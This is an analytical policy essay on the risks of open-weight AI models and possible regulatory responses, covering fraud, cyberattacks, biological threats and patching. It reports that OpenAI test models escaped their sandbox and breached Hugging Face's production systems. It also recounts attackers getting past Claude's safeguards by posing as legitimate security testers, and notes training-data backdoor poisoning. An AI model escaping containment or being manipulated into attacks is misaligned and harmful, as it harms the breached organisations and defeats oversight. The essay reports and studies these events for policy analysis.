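Most of the evidence on fraud here comes from hosted models. OpenAI's investigators found scam operations, apparently in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to build fake investment websites and invent financial advisers. WSFL-TV reports that they also caught users asking ChatGPT to adjust phishing software that would eventually run on DeepSeek. OpenAI could see the preparation on its own service but not the later use of DeepSeek.

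A local model would suit a fraudster who wanted to avoid bans, but OpenAI's cases can't show how many fraudsters use one. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams three times as often as scammers used it to create them. That ratio can't be applied to local models, because their users may have very different aims.

Some companion websites offer sexual conversations with simulated child characters and generate illegal images alongside the chat. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that members of the public found such sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. Operators cause the harm by leaving out filters or designing a service for abuse, and users don't need to download anything. The foundation's account doesn't establish whether the underlying models are open-weight.

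Extremist use of local text models is harder to trace than image abuse. A leaflet or forum post rarely contains a sign of which model wrote it, and the author may have edited it. Investigators might find a model on a suspect's computer, but they would then have to work out whether it contributed anything the suspect couldn't have written or found elsewhere. None of the cases described here is an extremist attack or campaign that investigators traced to a local text model, but that absence is weak evidence of how common such use is.

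The same problem affects evidence about vulnerable users. Outside testers could catch the GPT-4o update that encouraged self-harm because everyone shared one service. Someone in distress who talks to a local model may get good answers, but no provider can notice if the conversations get worse over several weeks. If a conversation contributes to a suicide, relatives may never learn about the conversation. None of the evidence above measures how often local chatbots harm vulnerable people, so it can't show whether they are safer or more dangerous than hosted ones.

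### Hugging Face and the incidents involving closed models

One of the best-known uses of an open-weight model in a real cyberattack was defensive. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, with the usual filters switched off. InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox* (2026) reports that the models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Researchers later reconstructed about 17,600 actions connected with the breach, according to InfoCom.

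Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Papadatos's objection is strong for organisations with few security staff, but the case does show that a capable defender can use an open-weight model during a real emergency. Open models have particular advantages here, since a defender may need to analyse malicious code that a closed provider's filters would block, or may not want to send confidential logs to another company. Hugging Face may not have needed open weights, though, because a closed model available to vetted defenders might have done as well.

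Closed models were also involved in some of the most serious intrusions on record. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026) reports that one attacker used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and access 400 million records between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Claude generated and executed about three-quarters of the commands used to control the compromised computers. It repeatedly questioned the attacker's authority to do the work, but the attacker eventually got past its safeguards.

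In an earlier campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a group linked to China used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. AI carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, and the attackers succeeded in a few cases. They had disguised the work as legitimate security testing.

These incidents are strong evidence that hosting a model doesn't reliably prevent serious misuse, but much weaker evidence that closed models are more dangerous than open ones. This is because attackers had good reason to choose the strongest models available, and providers' records make misuse of hosted models easier to document. The Hugging Face breach differs from the other incidents because OpenAI's own models caused it during a test, without direction from an outside criminal.

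### The absence of a mass-casualty event

Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty event to an open-weight model. This counts against any prediction that the first capable releases would quickly lead to catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence about the risk from current models, because the record covers a short period and such events would be rare.

If such events happen at a constant average rate, seeing none in *t* years rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*t* a year. DeepSeek-R1 came out almost 1.9 years before December 2026, so a count that starts there rules out only rates above about 1.6 events a year. The chance of seeing none over that period would have been 82% if the annual chance of an event were 10%, and 98% if it were 1%, so the record barely distinguishes between these two risks.

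The difficulty of tracing local models probably explains less here than it does for fraud or hacking, because after a mass killing police would search suspects' computers and reconstruct their preparations, which would give them a better chance of finding a downloaded model. More likely, earlier models gave too little help, or would-be attackers lacked the materials and practical skill. Neither obstacle is sure to last as models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only a month by early December 2026, which is probably much less time than someone would need to prepare a biological attack with its help.

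## Restricting open models, preparing for them, and the case for having them

If developers keep publishing weights a few months behind the frontier, anyone will soon be able to privately run models with the dangerous abilities of today's closed models. Governments can try to prevent this, or they can use the months before it happens to prepare. Limits on publishing weights work only if every capable developer follows them. Faster software updates and checks on orders for synthetic DNA help no matter who publishes the model, but many organisations can't set up such defences in a few months. Restrictions would also deprive lawful users of some benefits of open models, though older open models could still provide some of these.

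### How much of the lag defenders can use

Preparation time, as AISI uses the term, is the lag seen from the defenders' side. Before it protects anyone, defenders have to notice the new ability, build a defence and install it. If they haven't finished when the weights come out, they are exposed for

time to notice + time to build + time to install − lag.

Suppose open models lag the frontier by five months and a hospital group needs seven months to install security fixes on all its machines. Even if software makers found and fixed every relevant flaw on the first day, the hospitals would be exposed for two months. If noticing the ability takes a month and writing the fixes takes another, the exposure lasts four months. The hospitals could avoid this exposure by installing fixes in three months instead of seven, or every developer could hold back its weights for four more months. A delay of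 11 days, like Z.ai's with GLM-5.3, would shorten the four-month exposure by about a tenth.

Seven months is a slow time for fixing a software flaw, but a large minority of fixes take a long time or never happen. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. The records cover flaws that the US government lists as already exploited by attackers. In 2025, 35% of cases, each being one flaw on one system, were still unfixed four weeks after the flaw was listed, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% of cases, or 47 million, had no fix in prospect. Even if open models lagged closed ones by several years, that might not help the owners of those systems.

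The typical fix is much quicker. Verizon put the median time to fully patch a flaw at 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. A five-month lag leaves enough time for a typical patch, so the danger lies mostly with the slowest organisations and the machines nobody updates.

Using AI to find flaws during the lag can also slow the last step, installing the fixes. A hospital that struggles to install ten fixes a month gains little from a model that finds a hundred more flaws. Organisations closed more cases in 2025 than ever before, but they fell further behind as the total rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million. In May 2026 Britain's NCSC told organisations to expect a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers more flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

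The lag also gives an organisation only one chance to speed up its updates. When an open model can turn public fixes into attacks within days, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, an organisation that takes longer to install updates will be exposed again with every fix.

### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Dangerous abilities would spread eventually even if nobody published weights, because it keeps getting cheaper to train a model to a given level. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this with a simple model in which the performance a developer can get depends on what it spends on computing and improves every year with better chips and methods. Under the access effect, a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more groups can afford it. Under the performance effect, a fixed budget buys a better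 model each year, so the biggest spenders keep reaching new abilities first.

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. If a dangerous ability initially cost $100 million and that cost fell at the same rate, it would be about $27 million after one year, $7 million after two and $500,000 after four. Meanwhile, the company that spent the first $100 million could spend the same again and get something better. The rate for language models may be quite different, but the pattern would be similar.

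The model's basic form assumes that everyone trains their own AI. Published weights shorten the wait for people who use them instead. In the example, a company with $27 million reaches the ability after one year and a university group with $500,000 after four. If the company publishes its weights, the university group and anyone else who can rent a server also have the ability after one year. Withholding weights can therefore delay people with small budgets by years, but rich companies and governments by much less.

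Pilz and colleagues list several reasons why the leaders' advantage may be larger or smaller than this. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows when a task has a performance ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so a company with a hundred times the budget can hardly do better than a student. Some harmful tasks probably have ceilings as well. Once a model can write a phishing email that fools most people, a better model adds little, leaving the leaders no advantage that defenders could use.

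### When the leaders' better models protect everyone else

Some people argue that a dangerous open model matters less if defenders always have a stronger closed one. This argument is strongest for software. A stronger model can find many of the flaws that a weaker one would find later, and the software's maker can send the same fix to every user at almost no cost. Firefox's developers used Claude to find and fix flaws before the weights of any comparable model were public. Even if models stopped improving and open ones caught up, the leading labs would have more chips and could run many more copies to search for flaws.

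But the fixes protect only people who install them. Some defensive tools also need permissions that an organisation may not want to give. Pilz and colleagues point out that an automated defence system may need direct access to sensitive networks and the power to act without human approval, and that protecting people from AI manipulation could mean monitoring their private messages.

Biological attacks are much harder to defend against in this way. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid-19 vaccine programme.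 A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected into people, and a better model speeds up only part of that work.

Amodei treats this as a worry that testing should settle. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that slow physical steps delay attackers too, at least with mid-2025 models. But that is not very reassuring if defenders take even longer.

The two fields also differ in how long a published model stays dangerous. A hacking model becomes somewhat less dangerous as people fix the flaws it can find. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen doesn't become obsolete in the same way, so publishing a model with that knowledge would be a more lasting mistake.

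Much of biological defence doesn't depend on AI or on knowing which pathogen is coming, so a government can stockpile masks, monitor for new diseases and screen DNA orders before any model has the dangerous ability.

### Toner's case for adaptation

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases a policy on this use of time in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

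Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed capability. A frontier policy deals with the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, and it can follow them as they grow. Helping a novice attack the power grid is a fixed capability, and the number of people who could obtain it keeps rising. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become more intrusive and less effective.

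Toner therefore recommends treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer" and using it for large defensive projects, such as helping the operators of power and water systems rebuild their security. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for example by running trials of how much a model helps novices.

The buffer may be too short. Toner described a lag of months or years, and by 2026 testers were measuring four to eight months. Toner concedes that several new threats within a few years could overwhelm this approach, and that new techniques could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The second possibility no longer looks remote, since post-training alone made the GLM models much better at building exploits. Toner claims only that adaptation is a better bet than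 indefinite control.

Pilz and colleagues also want society to prepare, but they think governments should be ready to restrict abilities that heavily favour attackers. Toner accepts short delays too, and observes that many supporters of non-proliferation, when pressed, say they want a delay of a year or two. The dispute is sharpest over abilities against which society can't build an adequate defence in that time. For those, a longer restriction would be very valuable even if some people got around it.

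In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against restrictions. If non-proliferation delays the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months, they write, a government that wants a longer delay will have to keep expanding its powers, first over open weights, then over hosted access and perhaps over the movement of researchers. The government would also be relying on a single barrier, which one cheaper training method could break. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later rolled back the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

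Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free tools have found software flaws faster than any human for years, and that defenders ended up using them most. The comparison is weaker for GLM-5.3, which also builds attacks that exploit the flaws it finds. They agree that the transition won't be smooth by default and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

Their explanation of why governments neglect such defences is also a reason not to rely on those defences. Building them takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting an AI company may take one order from the president. A government that is bad at building defences may waste whatever time it gets. But restrictions have the same problem, since the months they add are also wasted if nobody prepares.

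#### Waiting for a first disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects open weights to prove unsustainable but opposes spending political effort on an early ban. He argues that people resist preparing for a disaster but react strongly after the first small one, so serious hacking or a minor biological attack would bring restrictions anyway, and everyone keeps the benefits of open weights until then. He also argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody.

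The best objection Alexander names to waiting for a small attack before banning open models is that attempts are so rare, and progress so fast, that a small attack may not happen before a catastrophic one. A ban after the first disaster also wouldn't remove the weights already on private machines. Attackers could keep using and improving the best model published before the ban. Waiting is safe only if that model is still well short of enabling a catastrophe, and a small attack would be poor evidence that it is.

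### What people would lose without the best open weights

Supporters of restrictions often reply that people could still use older or smaller open models. Whether those would be good enough depends on the benefit in question and the kind of limit. If the law let developers publish anything a year behind the frontier, the permitted models would keep improving. A limit at a fixed level of ability would eventually prohibit even models that run on a laptop, as small models improved.

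**Privacy.** An older model running on a hospital's own machines would be good enough to summarise patients' notes or search files. Using an older model would be a bigger disadvantage in work where the quality of advice matters, such as a difficult diagnosis, and in contests such as lawsuits, where being slightly worse than the other side can decide the result.

**Independence.** Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that in June 2026, after the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. The Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* values open weights because they stop one foreign government from switching off another country's AI overnight. An older model could keep essential services running in such an emergency, but it would be a poor substitute for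 a country that wanted its companies to compete with American ones for years.

Open weights don't guarantee independence either. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives away weights and sells the technology around them, so that users still come to depend on Chinese suppliers. A government can also influence a model through its training, and users who control the files can't easily check what the training put into them. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. Nobody has publicly shown that a state planted a backdoor in a Chinese model, but researchers have found that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can create one.

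Some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, requires access to a model's weights. Researchers can often develop a method on an older model, but they need the strongest models to study behaviour that appears only in those. Developers could give selected researchers controlled access to these models, as Pilz and colleagues suggest, but the developers would then have a say in who studies their products.

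**Competition.** Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, argues that open weights create rivalry among chip makers, cloud companies and application developers as well as among model developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that anyone can build a specialised tool around an open model, while the owner of a closed system will build only a limited number. For competition, older open models are a weak substitute for newer ones. They would still hold down the price of easy work, but the companies with the best closed models could charge more for everything else.

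Open models can help defenders who are outside closed providers' vetted programmes. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 breach because safeguards on the leading closed models had blocked its requests for help analysing the attack, according to the Manhattan Institute. A much older open model might have failed at that analysis. Closed providers could reduce the need for open models by approving more defenders before an emergency, though a small company may not think to apply until it is attacked.

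Other evidence suggests that older weights are still very useful to defenders. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, two security firms got comparable results from older open-weight models. R Street concludes that the restriction failed to contain Mythos Preview's abilities, but the results also weaken the claim that defenders need the newest weights. The firms may have had an easier task than Mythos Preview did, since Anthropic had already announced that certain programs contained serious flaws.

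The letter says that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Open releases create part of that need, because each one also strengthens attackers. The argument is stronger when the attackers would have had a capable model anyway, as with a government that has its own.

**Concentrated power and surveillance.** If a few companies run all capable AI, they and the governments with authority over them can read people's requests and decide which to allow. Monitoring that catches hackers could also identify dissidents or journalists' sources. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once proposed a way into all encrypted messages, so a demand for access to people's conversations with AI is plausible. Alexander describes the choice as between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

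An older model is mostly adequate for keeping conversations private, because drafting a leaflet or asking about one's legal rights doesn't take the best AI. It does much less to balance power, which depends on how one side's AI compares with the other's. Even the best open weights help only partly with that, because a company with a million chips can run vastly more copies than a citizen with one, and a government can use open models to watch its citizens. Amodei mainly fears authoritarian governments with powerful models that they never publish, and open releases elsewhere would not prevent that.

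The strongest reasons to allow the open release of recent weights are competition, long-term independence and helping defenders in an emergency. For most private use and much research, a rolling delay of about a year would do less harm than supporters of open weights tend to suggest.

### Comparing the responses

| Response | Does it work if one capable developer abroad declines? | Cost to lawful users |
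|---|---|---|
| Withholding weights above a risk threshold | No, except as pressure on developers that want access to the market | They lose the strongest open models |
| Staged release | Only until someone else publishes an equally capable model | A wait of weeks or months |
| Duties on hosts and model-sharing sites | Partly; foreign hosts and private copies escape | Less privacy, some wrongly blocked requests |
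| Customer checks at compute providers | Partly; foreign providers and privately owned machines escape | Less anonymity, more paperwork |
| Screening DNA orders | Yes, if DNA suppliers take part | Small delays for biologists |
| Faster patching | Yes | Staff time, and outages when an update goes wrong |
| Scheduled American open releases | Yes, as an alternative supply; foreign weights stay available | Almost none |

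#### Thresholds and staged release

A threshold requires a test, but there is no common test. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They want developers to open models in tiers, taking each step only after safety has been demonstrated. Anthropic wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes also testing how well an open model's refusals resist removal.

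Governments have little direct power over a developer abroad. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market depend on passing the tests. That could influence Moonshot, whose licence for Kimi K3 is designed to earn money from large hosts, but the condition wouldn't stop attackers from downloading a model that failed. Amodei makes the same point against banning American businesses from using Chinese models: "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

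Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons because they would endanger China too. An agreement on hacking seems less likely, since governments use hacking themselves.

Licensing could harm lawful developers even when their models are safe. An article in Lawfare warns that a review with unknown standards could reward good relations with the government, and that rules about public release don't cover models a company uses only internally. American courts may also limit licensing. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing law.

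Staged release takes much less away from lawful users, because they eventually get the model. But the time to prepare ends when the first developer publishes. If one company holds back a dangerous model for three months and another publishes an equally capable one after a month, defenders gain one month. In the hospital example, hospitals would still be exposed for a month even if defenders had the full three months.

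#### Hosts and compute providers

The Combating Terrorism Center also proposes extending safety obligations to the companies that host open models. The rules could require hosts to run classifiers, keep records for a time and ban abusive customers, whatever the model's origin. This would catch careless attackers and those without their own hardware, and some of the 2026 attacks ran through hosted models. But the Zhuhai hacker used DeepSeek's own service in China, which American or European rules might not cover. Customers of hosts that now store nothing would lose some privacy, and small hosts might not be able to afford the staff needed to comply.

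Model-sharing sites could take down versions modified not to refuse requests. This would make them harder for casual users to find, but anyone with the original weights can make another.

Cloud companies could check who rents their chips, look for suspicious activity and shut down harmful systems. Pilz and colleagues recommend such checks and note that AWS has already used its power over customers, banning the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. These checks work better for large training runs than for misuse of finished models. An attacker can run GLM-5.3 by renting eight chips for two days, a rental that looks like thousands of others. Knowing the customer's identity would mainly help investigators afterwards, and only if the identity was real. Similarly, Toner argues that chip export controls can limit who builds giant clusters but can't stop someone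 from keeping eight chips in a basement.

Checking everyone who downloads a model would be far more restrictive. According to another Just Security article, export controls on open models would require such checks, destroy the core of open access and still do little about domestic misuse.

#### DNA orders and software updates

Screening DNA orders targets a physical step that an attacker can't copy from the internet. The company making the DNA compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks the customer before filling a suspicious order. The check is the same whichever model, if any, helped design the sequence. But it relies on suppliers instead of model developers, and an attacker could look for a supplier that doesn't screen, disguise a sequence, or get a natural pathogen elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend also tracking dangerous materials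 and having trusted experts test the controls by trying to get past them.

Faster patching needs no cooperation from AI developers either, and it also protects against human hackers and closed models. But organisations have limited capacity to patch. In Qualys's records, the median time from detecting a flaw to closing a case stayed at nine days while the backlog grew. Abbasi concludes that organisations must let software install many fixes without waiting for human approval, though Qualys sells software for this kind of work and stands to gain from the advice. Rushed updates seem to have caused several outages in autumn 2026, and a hospital may reasonably fear a failed update as much as an attack. Public money for schools, hospitals and small utilities would probably help more than another warning, since many of them know they are behind.

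#### Scheduled American releases

The Manhattan Institute wants to increase the supply of open weights. American AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In exchange, the institute would require companies that use this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American models instead of building on Chinese ones.

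This would address several worries about dependence on China and keep prices low. Chinese weights would still be available, so attackers would have as many options as before. The institute admits that few models would be suitable, because each has to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developer's business. By Raschka's figures, beating Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability in early December 2026 would have required a model better than Claude Fable 5.1, which was then only three months old. Companies that earn money from such models would resist. A somewhat weaker American model might still attract customers who distrust Chinese ones, and would be easier to justify on safety grounds.

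The evaluation would also need a fixed limit, at least for biological abilities. If it measured only what each model adds to the Chinese models already public, it would allow the series of small increases in ability that OpenAI's researchers warned about with gpt-oss, especially if Chinese developers judged their own models against American ones in the same way.
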